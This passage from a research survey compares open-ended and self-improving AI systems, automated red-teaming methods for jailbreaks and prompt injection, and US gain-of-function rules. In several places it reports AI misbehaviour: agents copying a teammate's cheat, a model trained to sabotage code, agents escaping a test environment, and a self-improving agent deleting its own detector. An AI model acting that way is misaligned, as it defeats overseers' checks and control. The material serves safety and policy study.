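| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed modification procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Existing solution written by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero on papers only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right one. The new system's lead over the hand-adapted version is not statistically significant, but it saved the work of adapting by hand. On the coding benchmark, it did about as well as its predecessor.

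Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested transfer by using hyperagents that had evolved on papers and robots to create agents for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original hyperagent made essentially no progress on this in 50 rounds, while the evolved ones made substantial progress. Some had invented tools that help with any task, such as a permanent memory and a record of which changes had worked. The system had therefore improved its ability to improve, but the researchers say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement, because the language model, the tasks and the scoring were all fixed.

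The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all its descendants instead of its own score, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes that agents share their experience, which they can't do if each line of descent evolves alone.

### Companies built on self-improvement

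Companies pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, raised more than $3 billion in six months, according to the Chinese business article *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (虎嗅网, October 2026). Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, a central developer of AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion. Discovery Loop, whose founders include Google DeepMind's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, raised $1 billion.

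Mirendil, founded by two former Anthropic researchers, raised $200 million to sell self-improving AI research (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). Recursive Superintelligence, led by Richard Socher, raised $650 million and committed $410 million of it to a single computing contract with Amazon (Dina, 2026, *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*). Since that is almost two-thirds of the money it raised, Recursive evidently does not expect better search methods to replace large amounts of computing.

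These companies don't all use open-ended search, and 虎嗅网 describes several competing technical approaches. It also reports that none of the companies had completed the loop, and that Recursive had shown no verifiable results despite a valuation of nearly $4.7 billion.

### Three routes from safety work to capability

Safety research could speed up the development of systems like these by improving a shared algorithm, by supplying parts such as judges and mutators, or by producing test data that others use for training.

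The shared algorithm is the most obvious link between capability and safety research, but so far the influence has run mostly from capability research to safety. Jeff Clune helped invent MAP-Elites in 2015 and is a senior researcher on the Darwin Gödel Machine. FunSearch combined language models with evolving populations before Rainbow Teaming appeared. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper cites Rainbow Teaming as one of seven works supporting open-ended exploration, but its rule for choosing parents comes from an earlier exploration algorithm. Nobody has shown that a capability project used an improvement to the algorithm that came from a safety project.

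Shared researchers may link the safety and capability work more strongly than the papers do. Minqi Jiang and Jakob Foerster worked on both Rainbow Teaming and Hyperagents. When Samvelyan and colleagues applied Rainbow Teaming to trivia questions instead of jailbreaks, they also presented it as a possible route to open-ended self-improvement. For these researchers, safety testing was one application of a method they already wanted to develop. That makes it hard to say which use contributed to the other, and it is a reason to doubt that the method would have stalled without the safety application.

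Components such as judges and mutators could transfer more easily from safety projects. Rainbow Teaming's pairwise judge and similarity filter would suit other searches, but neither AlphaEvolve nor the Darwin Gödel Machine is known to use them. The closest real case is Xiaomi's hack agent, but Xiaomi built it for its own training, so it is an example of a shared technique, not a documented transfer.

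There is direct, small-scale evidence that test data can raise capability. Zhao and colleagues retrained robot models on the results of their failure search, and the models got better at difficult scenes. In contrast, fine-tuning a small Llama 2 model on Rainbow Teaming's prompts made it safer but not more capable. Training on the trivia questions might improve a language model's capability, but this has not been shown.

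Google DeepMind also says AlphaEvolve has helped develop safety mitigations for frontier models, but it gives no details.

### How much progress comes from these methods

No published study measures how much archive-based search, larger training runs and reinforcement learning have each contributed to recent progress in AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments partly test the contribution of search, because the researchers ran both the starting agent and the evolved agent with other language models.

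| Benchmark | Language model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

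On Polyglot, replacing the model raised the crude starting agent's score to 35.6%, more than the evolutionary search had achieved with the original model. With the better models, the evolved code added just over one point. On SWE-bench, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the crude agent, but the evolved code added 40 points. Overwriting whole files is evidently a severe handicap when editing large projects, whatever the model.

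The SWE-bench result doesn't show that evolutionary search was needed, because human engineers had already built agents about as good as the evolved one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that closed commercial agents were better, and that stronger models already allowed simpler agent code on the benchmarks of the time. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody has published the same comparison for the models of late 2026.

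AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in training time means that a 100-day training run finishes a day early. The 0.7% increase in usable computing capacity is worth a lot of money to Google but is small compared with a new data centre. These figures leave out the later chip designs, the engineers' time saved and any gains Google has not published, so the true contribution is larger. However, Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with better language models, so part of what it achieves comes from scale.

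AI systems now do a large share of AI research by other means. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude's choice of what to do next at a difficult point in a project matched a human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

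Those figures describe a general-purpose model whose ability comes mainly from large-scale training and reinforcement learning. An archive is one way to organise such a model's attempts, and early trials by Wen and colleagues suggest it is not always the best. On the public evidence, archive-based methods have made a small contribution to frontier models, and little or none of that contribution came from safety research.

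This could change, since the archive mattered a great deal in both Gödel machine experiments, and a stronger model would add better variations to it. Companies also say little about how they generate practice tasks for reinforcement learning, so open-ended methods might already be used there more than outsiders can see.

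## Gain-of-function rules in biology as a model for judging this research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism, usually a pathogen, new or stronger properties, often to study defences. Since 2011 biologists have argued over whether the knowledge gained from the riskiest of this work justifies the danger. The US government has paused the work, reviewed it and then banned federal funding for part of it. The same argument applies to research that trains AI systems to attack, cheat or self-improve.

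### From the bird-flu studies to the 2026 ban

In the early 2000s more than 60% of people known to have caught the H5N1 bird flu virus died, but the virus rarely passed between people. Two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, created viruses that spread between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. They wanted to know which genetic changes would let H5N1 spread among mammals, so that health authorities could watch for those changes in wild viruses. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

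When the teams tried to publish, a US biosecurity advisory board asked them to wait because the details might help someone build a weapon. Early in 2012 an international group of flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work. The pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, and both papers came out that year.

In 2014 the US government stopped new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Researchers could still test naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous. NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits, as Gryphon employees Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) describe in *Basic Scholarship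 in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*. In 2017 the White House published guidance on reviewing such proposals before funding them, and NIH lifted the pause that December. A 2024 policy merged this review with older rules on dual-use biology.

A May 2025 executive order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy. It also called for a strategy to govern research that isn't federally funded, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable (虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026).

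The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. It bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection;
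4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts it infects;
6. making a host population more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an extinct agent.

Research that only could lead to a banned outcome can still get funding after an independent board confirms that the ban doesn't cover it. Earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens, while the new policy covers any biological agent. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), its director called the policy the first explicit prohibition.

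Even people who wanted tighter rules have criticized the wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of the bird-flu work, told reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology says it will hamper the response to future outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

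Funding agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to publish guidance on applying the policy. In late November, Harvard Medical School was still telling institutions to watch for the guidance in its list of policy changes, and the projects that NIH had flagged remained paused.

### Two estimates of the same risk

Both sides tried to quantify the danger. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause and estimated the danger by multiplying three quantities in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*.

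expected deaths per laboratory-year = P(a worker is infected) · P(the infection spreads worldwide) · deaths in the pandemic

They estimated the chance of a laboratory infection from US records of high-containment laboratories, which showed 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. They used models to estimate the chance that an infection would spread uncontrollably, which ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year. To estimate deaths, they assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. The result is 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work.

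The paper puts the death toll of the smallest pandemic at 2 million, and the ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* repeats that figure. It appears to be a mistake, because the paper's own inputs give about 17 million deaths (24% of 7 billion, times 1%), and only a number of that size leads to the 2,000 expected deaths.

Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that the records described ordinary laboratories, not his own. He started from the same data and lowered the estimated risk step by step.

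1. None of the four infections involved a virus, so the rate for viruses is below 1 in 70,000 per year for each person with access.
2. Airtight cabinets, training and other precautions cut this by a factor of 10.
3. Vaccination prevents 65% of the remaining infections.
4. Prompt antiviral treatment prevents 80% of those still left.
5. A vaccinated, treated person gives off a hundredth as much virus.
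6. Quarantine cuts that person's contacts from about 100 to one or none, another factor of 100.
7. Viruses adapted to ferrets spread at most half as well among people.

Ten people had access to his laboratory, so the comparison per laboratory is as follows.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that a worker is infected | 0.2% | 0.0001% |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
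| Average wait for an infection that spreads | about 800 to 10,000 years | 33 billion to 400 billion years |

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. The three round numbers in Fouchier's list (10, 100 and 100) multiply to 100,000, which leaves a factor of about 400 for everything else. He wrote that nobody had measured how well each precaution works, and he called his factor of 10 an assumption.

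Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) answered in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* that the factor of 10 and the quarantine factor were arbitrary, and that vaccines and drugs would probably cut infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8. They added that seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, which is close to their original figure of 0.2%. That figure also came from laboratories where many workers already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so reducing it further for these counts them twice.

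Their best objection is that multiplying the factors is valid only if the protections fail independently, and several of them depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If nobody notices an infection, neither the antiviral treatment nor the quarantine will be used. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of high containment because they believed it was harmless, so the first laboratory's precautions did not protect people in the second. Bowkis and colleagues rely on the same point when they warn about shared blind spots in automated alignment research.

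Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure has weaknesses too, and they listed several. Most such work takes place in laboratories with better containment than the average in their data, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this kind of US research would cause a pandemic, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. That estimate covers the whole country rather than one laboratory, so it is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but it is far closer to theirs than to Fouchier's. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as dangerous as accidents.

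### The tests behind the rules

One test is whether a safer method could produce the same knowledge. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, take this test from the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 statement of research ethics. The code allows an experiment that risks human life only if its benefits outweigh the risk and no safer method can provide them. Lipsitch and Inglesby compare a risky experiment with spending the same money on other flu research, vaccines or surveillance, and count only the experiment's extra benefit in its favour. The 2026 policy has no explicit test of this kind. It requires an assessment of risks and benefits, and a plan that changes the experiment so that none of the seven outcomes occurs.

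The benefit should also be specific. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that risky experiments might bring benefits nobody can foresee, but the experiments that would replace them might do so too. The bird-flu researchers claimed that their work would improve predictions of which wild viruses threaten people. Nobody could check this claim, because nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain before the pandemic.

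The dispute over numbers was about containment, but Fouchier's argument that the risk was lower also implied that the benefit was smaller. He had once described his creation as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and later argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would spread less well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave a simplified example. If only one in four such viruses is dangerous to people, the risk falls to a quarter, which is still very high. But three out of four warnings based on these experiments would then be about viruses that are mostly harmless to humans, and health authorities would waste resources responding to them.

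The last test is who decides. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no stake in the outcome to direct the risk assessment. Under the 2026 policy, the lead researcher must state in writing whether a project might fall under the ban. A committee of at least five people at the researcher's institution then helps analyse the risks. The independent board gives the funding agency a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and may check up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers reported no concern. A researcher who makes a false statement can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

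### What would count as gain of function in AI

The 2014 pause drew a useful line between making a virus more dangerous and testing one that already exists. Most of the searches in earlier sections are on the testing side. Adaptive stress testing and Rainbow Teaming leave the aircraft software or the chatbot unchanged and record how it fails. Dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model can, for example, help with a cyberattack, are also on the testing side if evaluators only prompt the model. If they first train it to be better at cyberattacks, to see how capable a misuser could make it, they have given it a new and harmful property.

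Researchers who train attacker models also do this, as do those who make models misbehave on purpose. AI researchers call these misbehaving models "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. Anthropic's 2025 cheating experiment is a clear case, since it produced a model that sabotaged code. It would also do fairly well on the test of specific benefit, because the researchers found a training method that largely prevented the wider misbehaviour.

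A rule written like the biological one would not cover AlphaEvolve or the Darwin Gödel Machine, because writing better programs doesn't look like a harmful outcome. It would mostly burden people who openly look for harmful behaviour, while missing systems like these, whose effects may be larger. The tuberculosis projects show the opposite error, in which a broad definition stops work that few people would call a pandemic risk.

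The 2026 policy addresses AI only where it meets biology. It exempts purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The rules start to apply when someone proposes to make what the computer designed. The White House will convene a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology, but Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy stops short of a ban. Drawing the line at physical production is reasonable in biology, since a design on a computer infects nobody. AI systems have no later physical step at which a reviewer could intervene, because a working jailbreak or a self-improving agent is already the finished product.

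### Differences that favour the AI research

The largest difference is that pathogens spread by themselves, whereas somebody has to type in a jailbreak each time. The expected deaths in the 2014 estimate are so high because one infected worker can start an outbreak that infects a quarter of the world's population.

This difference is smaller for agents. In Vaid's experiments, most agents that saw a teammate's successful cheat copied it, so a harmful behaviour can pass between agents through a shared file. The OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 did so without a person directing each step.

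Developers can also repair AI systems. One round of training more than halved the success rate of a new Rainbow Teaming search. Such repairs are partial and don't reach downloaded copies of open models, but biology has no equivalent that works this fast. No one has ever stopped an easily transmissible flu virus from spreading globally once it was widespread.

A prompt also reveals a flaw that the model already has and that an attacker could find without the researcher's help, whereas the ferret viruses might never have arisen in nature. Defenders could reply that the studies proved such viruses were possible, which some flu experts had doubted, but that proof required making the virus. A red teamer can prove that a chatbot is vulnerable without making it more vulnerable. Publishing the working prompts is a separate decision with its own risks.

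The benefits of red teaming are also much easier to check. A developer can train a model on the failures a search found, run a new search and measure the difference within days. Red teaming therefore has a far better case on the test of specific benefit than the bird-flu studies had.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's argument about harmless viruses still applies to deliberately misaligned models. Researchers usually keep these models small, which makes them safer but less informative about the strongest systems. A weaker model need not be proportionally less informative, however. The training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents developed on a small model mostly carried over to larger ones, so in that case researchers could keep much of the benefit while working with a weak model.

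### Differences that count against it

One objection to this model is that search algorithms are harder to contain than virus strains and have more uses. A laboratory can lock up or destroy a strain, but nobody can recall an algorithm after publication, and it improves whatever people apply it to. Published methods in biology pose a partly similar problem, which is why the advisory board tried to delay the bird-flu papers, and the 2026 policy counts information among the possible harms. But instructions for altering one virus help mainly with similar viruses, whereas MAP-Elites is equally useful to robot designers and jailbreakers. The documented spillover from safety work to capability is small so far, which weakens this objection for the established search methods.

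AI developers also lack an accident record showing how many risky agents they have run and how often one got out. The escape of July 2026 is one accident out of an unknown number of runs, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier could all start from 2,044 laboratory-years of reported infections, and their estimates still differed by a factor of 40 million. Anyone who now claims that a sandbox makes an agent a hundred times safer is choosing a round number, as Fouchier did.

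The rules also have limited reach because they depend on federal funding. The policy notes that stopping all such research would take new laws, and institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it. The rules for buying synthetic DNA have the same gap. From July 2027, federally funded scientists must buy it from suppliers that follow the government's screening policy, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to cover other buyers. Private companies pay for most frontier AI research, so a copy of the biological rules would apply to a university team testing chatbots on a government grant but not to the companies that build the chatbots. The provision that comes closest to covering those companies is a clause under which institutions that ignore the rules may lose future federal contracts, since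 AI companies also sell to the government.

Biology's reviewers also depend on prediction. Under the 2026 policy, a project has the potential for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with more than a trivial likelihood. Such predictions are hard to make for viruses and harder for an open-ended system, which by definition keeps surprising its observers. For example, reviewers assessing the Darwin Gödel Machine in advance probably would not have predicted that it would delete its own detector.

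For open-ended systems, the most useful part of the gain-of-function policy may be its rule for work already under way. Researchers must keep reassessing a project while it runs. If it may have met the definition of dangerous research, even unexpectedly, they must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. An AI laboratory could adopt the same rule for a self-improving agent without waiting for a law, provided that somebody outside the project receives the notice and has the authority to keep the agent stopped.

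## What the safety uses needed: established search or frontier open-ended systems

Rules that stop the riskiest projects do little harm to safety research if its useful results never depended on such projects. The table compares the cases described so far. Its dates are for the search methods, not the tests that used them.

| Case | Search method and date | Compute | Access to the target | Language model in the search | Main finding | Traced capability gain or misuse |
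|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | Monte Carlo tree search, 2007 | About 8,100 processor-hours for the comparison with TCAS | Random seeds and outcomes only | None | Near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 steered encounters | None |
| Joystick robot arm | MAP-Elites, 2015 | 10,000 short simulations per run | Simulator | None | Arm stops at the nearer of two bottles | None |
| Robots that follow instructions | Q-DEG, a 2026 variant of quality-diversity search | 3,200 attempts per search | Internal activity | None | Hundreds of varied scenes where robots sometimes fail | Retrained robots did better in hard scenes |
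| KataGo | AlphaZero-style training, 2018, with a frozen opponent | 2,223 GPU-days | Queries to its network | None | 97% wins against superhuman play | None |
| Game testing at Electronic Arts | Curiosity bonus, by 1991 | 320 agents for 24 hours | Ordinary play | None | Bugs that nobody had planted | None |
| Loopholes in training environments | Hacker and fixer agents, 2026 | Prompting only | The whole environment | Gemini 3 Flash | Agents can find and patch loopholes | Better environments for training any skill |
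| Rainbow Teaming | MAP-Elites, 2015 | 128 to 256 GPUs for two days | Queries only | Llama 2 70B | 92% of archived prompts work | None |
| DiscoPOP | Language model rewriting scored code, 2024 | About 100 training runs | Full | GPT-4 | A loss about as good as DPO | Training method for any preference |
| Automated alignment research | Teams of agents, 2026 | About 1,600 short training runs | Full | Claude Opus 4.8 | Better behaviour on all ten chosen failures | None, but similar loops raise capability |
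| AlphaEvolve | Archive plus language models, 2025 | Thousands of model outputs | The program it improves | Gemini | 1% less training time for Gemini | The gain is itself capability |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Growing archive of agents, 2025 | Two weeks, about $22,000 | The agent's own code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini | Coding score up from 20% to 50% | The gain is itself capability |

Eight of the eleven projects set out to find or fix failures. Of the other three, DiscoPOP's tests did not measure harm, and the last two projects aimed at better programs. Six of the eight used established search methods, and five of those six had no language model in the search. The remaining two of the eight, the hunt for loopholes and the automated alignment research, depended on recent agents. The automated alignment research is the strongest evidence that frontier systems can do safety work that older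 search can't, though people chose its ten failures and the benchmarks.

The established methods also appear to have spilled over less into capabilities. Among the six projects that used them, the only traced capability gain is in the retrained robots.

The table has a bias, though. Nobody could have tested ACAS X with a language model in 2015, so the older rows show that established search was enough to find something, but not whether newer methods would have found more. In comparisons on the same task, newer testers have sometimes done better than older ones, as the language-model tester TITAN did in games. Companies also publish only some of their safety testing.

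### Why a full archive is no longer open-ended

Suppose an observer wants to know which of the 100 kinds of attack in Rainbow Teaming's grid the search has found. In the notation of Hughes and colleagues, the artifact X_T is then the map of filled cells after round T, and the loss ℓ is the number of cells the observer predicts wrongly. A filled cell never becomes empty again, because a prompt leaves only when another replaces it. Call the round in which the last cell fills F. From then on, an observer who has seen the archive predicts 100 filled cells for every later round and is always right:

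𝔼[ℓ(t, T)] = 0 for all t ≥ F and all T > t

Novelty requires some later round T′ to have a larger expected loss than round T, but every later loss is also zero. Learnability requires the loss to fall as the observer sees more, and a loss of zero can't fall. The full archive therefore fails both conditions, and the search was at most finitely open-ended, up to round F. Round F comes early in a run. If each round put a prompt into a random cell, filling all 100 cells would take about 520 rounds on average, roughly a quarter of a 2,000-round run.

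Hughes and colleagues use the observer's choice of loss to represent what the observer finds interesting, so whether a search counts as open-ended depends on that choice. An observer who cares about exact wording still sees changes after round F, but these eventually stop if the judge's score has a maximum. If the judge only compares pairs of answers, the wording may keep changing, but every prompt still belongs to one of the same 100 categories. Storing more prompts per cell, as RainbowPlus does, doesn't add categories.

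This limit is partly an advantage for a safety reviewer, who can read the axes before the run and know what sort of material it will produce. That is impossible with a system that keeps inventing its own categories. However, the search will miss failures that fall outside the grid.

### Stronger targets may need stronger attackers

The best argument for frontier methods is that the targets keep improving. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by running four published attack methods, in which one language model tries to talk another into a harmful answer, on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attackers were 22 open models. The researchers had removed their safety training by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples, so that refusals would not hide an attacker's skill. Each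 attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests.

To measure capability they used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two scores:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The logit stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so moving from 90% to 95% counts for more than moving from 50% to 55%. In the middle of the fitted trends, the attack success rate (ASR) follows

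logit(ASR) = 1.73 · δ − 0.79

The table applies this formula to three invented pairs.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap δ | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.98 | 71% |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | −0.98 | 8% |

An attacker quickly loses most of its effectiveness once it falls behind its target. Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human red teamer would score 89.8% and forecast that people will also become less effective. By the same formula, a human attacker would succeed about 11% of the time against a target that scores 95%. A tester who keeps using a 2023 model as the mutator would find fewer failures each year and might conclude that the targets had become safe.

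Llama 2, in all three sizes, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 are important exceptions to the trend. They resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. These four models were also Rainbow Teaming's main targets, and its 70-billion-parameter mutator was at least as large as any of them. Rainbow Teaming's high success rates therefore don't show how well an attacker would do against a more capable target, and they also came from a looser test of success.

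Panfilov and colleagues also found that a better judge helps pick the best prompt from a batch but doesn't help the attacker write better prompts. Testers can do the picking afterwards, which saves money on judges but not on attackers. This finding may not hold for an archive search, where the judge decides which prompts become parents of the next ones.

### What later tests found

OpenAI has since built a much stronger attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page, email or file that hijack an agent reading it. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained it against several defender models that were learning at the same time. The attacker earned reward for successful, valid attacks, while the defenders earned it for resisting and finishing their original tasks. The training used about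 as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, making it the largest documented safety training run.

With a single attempt, an untrained GPT-5.5 roughly matched human red teamers on scenarios from a 2025 competition. It did better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. On ten data-theft tasks, the two models were about equal on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

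OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios then succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. However, GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, although it could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6 during the test. As with KataGo, an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself would be a harder test.

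GPT-Red supports the claim that strong targets need strong attackers. It gives less support to the claim that they need open-ended search, because its method, self-play, is decades old and its practice tasks came from OpenAI's existing training environments. The strength of the starting model and the scale were new. Wallace and colleagues hope for a "flywheel", in which each more robust model trains a stronger attacker. If this cycle repeated without a planned end, it would be closer to an open-ended system than a single training run is.

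Getting varied attacks still took deliberate work. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses made it probe each one and adapt. Tava's small attacker, which trained against only one defender, lost variety in much the same way.

In a second line of work, agents write the attack algorithm instead of the attack. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents 33 published methods and a script for scoring new ones. Against a model that filters harmful requests, the best agent-written method succeeded on 80% of requests held back from the search, compared with 48% for the best published method. Another agent-written method, developed on unrelated models, succeeded every time against a hardened Meta model, while the best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time.

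Those agents depended heavily on the established methods. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only one old algorithm, its lowest remaining error on the practice task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it started with the whole library. Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and tuning their settings. The researchers suspect that their set-up limited new ideas because agents could learn only from complete attack runs, so stronger results may follow.

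The older approach has kept working on newer targets. *EvoFlint* (2026) uses a quality-diversity archive of strategies for attacks that unfold over a whole conversation. Its average success rate was 72.1% across four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 44.0% for the best rival system. A single judge, GPT-4o, scored all the answers, and *EvoFlint* doesn't test how much the ranking depends on that judge. In *AgenticRed* (2026), GPT-5 designs the red-teaming system, but the three targets had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. One setting used the same model as attacker and target to avoid a capability mismatch, so this work doesn't test the hard case.

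### Unforeseen failures and the weak Go adversary

The other argument for open-ended methods is that testers can't write categories for failures nobody has imagined. *OpenART* (2026) offers evidence from tests of agents that work with files and tools, using a search that changes the agent's surroundings as well as its instructions. In one comparison using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent misbehaved in about 82% of tests when only the instructions changed, 92.5% when only the workspace changed, and about 95% when several parts changed together. With the instructions fixed, attacks through each of seven other parts also worked more than half the time. A grid of prompt categories, like Rainbow Teaming's, leaves these other routes untested.

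But 82% is already a high rate, and the search still varied parts from a list. Using a longer list than a prompt grid does is a smaller step than endlessly inventing new kinds of test.

Established search can also find failures nobody foresaw, provided its search space contains them. The joystick arm's unexpected fault, for example, was unrelated to the axes of the search grid. No Go expert had listed the ring attack as a category, and the search that found it used only the rules of Go and a reward for winning.

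The Go adversary, which beat KataGo but lost to beginners, is the clearest evidence that an attacker need not be as capable as its target. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find and remove the easy exploits, so the remaining ones could have been hard to find. Another team they cite trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of games when the target played without search and 65% when the target searched 800 positions per move.

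Taken literally, the formula for language models would predict almost no wins for such a weak player. The difference is practice, since Panfilov and colleagues gave general models instructions and a few dozen tries, while the Go adversary trained for thousands of GPU-days against one frozen opponent. Panfilov and colleagues say their study is limited because training a weak model to attack might make it far more effective than its general score suggests, though they note that attackers trained on one target often transfer poorly. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) cites trained attackers with only a billion parameters that succeeded against much larger models. Similarly, GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and outperformed it after practice.

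A tester whose attacker is falling behind can use a more capable model or train the attacker more against the particular target. Only the first option depends on frontier models. The second is expensive and works best when the tester can score success reliably. Scoring is easy in Go, where the rules decide who won, and harder for a chatbot, where a judge model can be wrong.

### Three positions on open-ended research

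Three groups of researchers have set out how safety and open-ended AI should fit together. The earliest paper, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020), treats the conflict between creativity and control as the central problem. In ordinary training, a designer rewards roughly the result they want, whereas in open-ended search they set conditions and hope that something useful emerges. Evolution, for example, rewarded only survival and reproduction but eventually produced human intelligence. The agents that emerge may also have drives of their own, which makes the designer's control over the result even less direct.

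They propose studying control now, in small systems where mistakes do little harm. One experiment would run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random numbers to see how far they diverge. Another would use a MAP-Elites grid and ask the algorithm to fill a list of desirable cells without discovering good solutions for a list of undesirable ones. Rainbow Teaming, by contrast, tries to fill the harmful cells.

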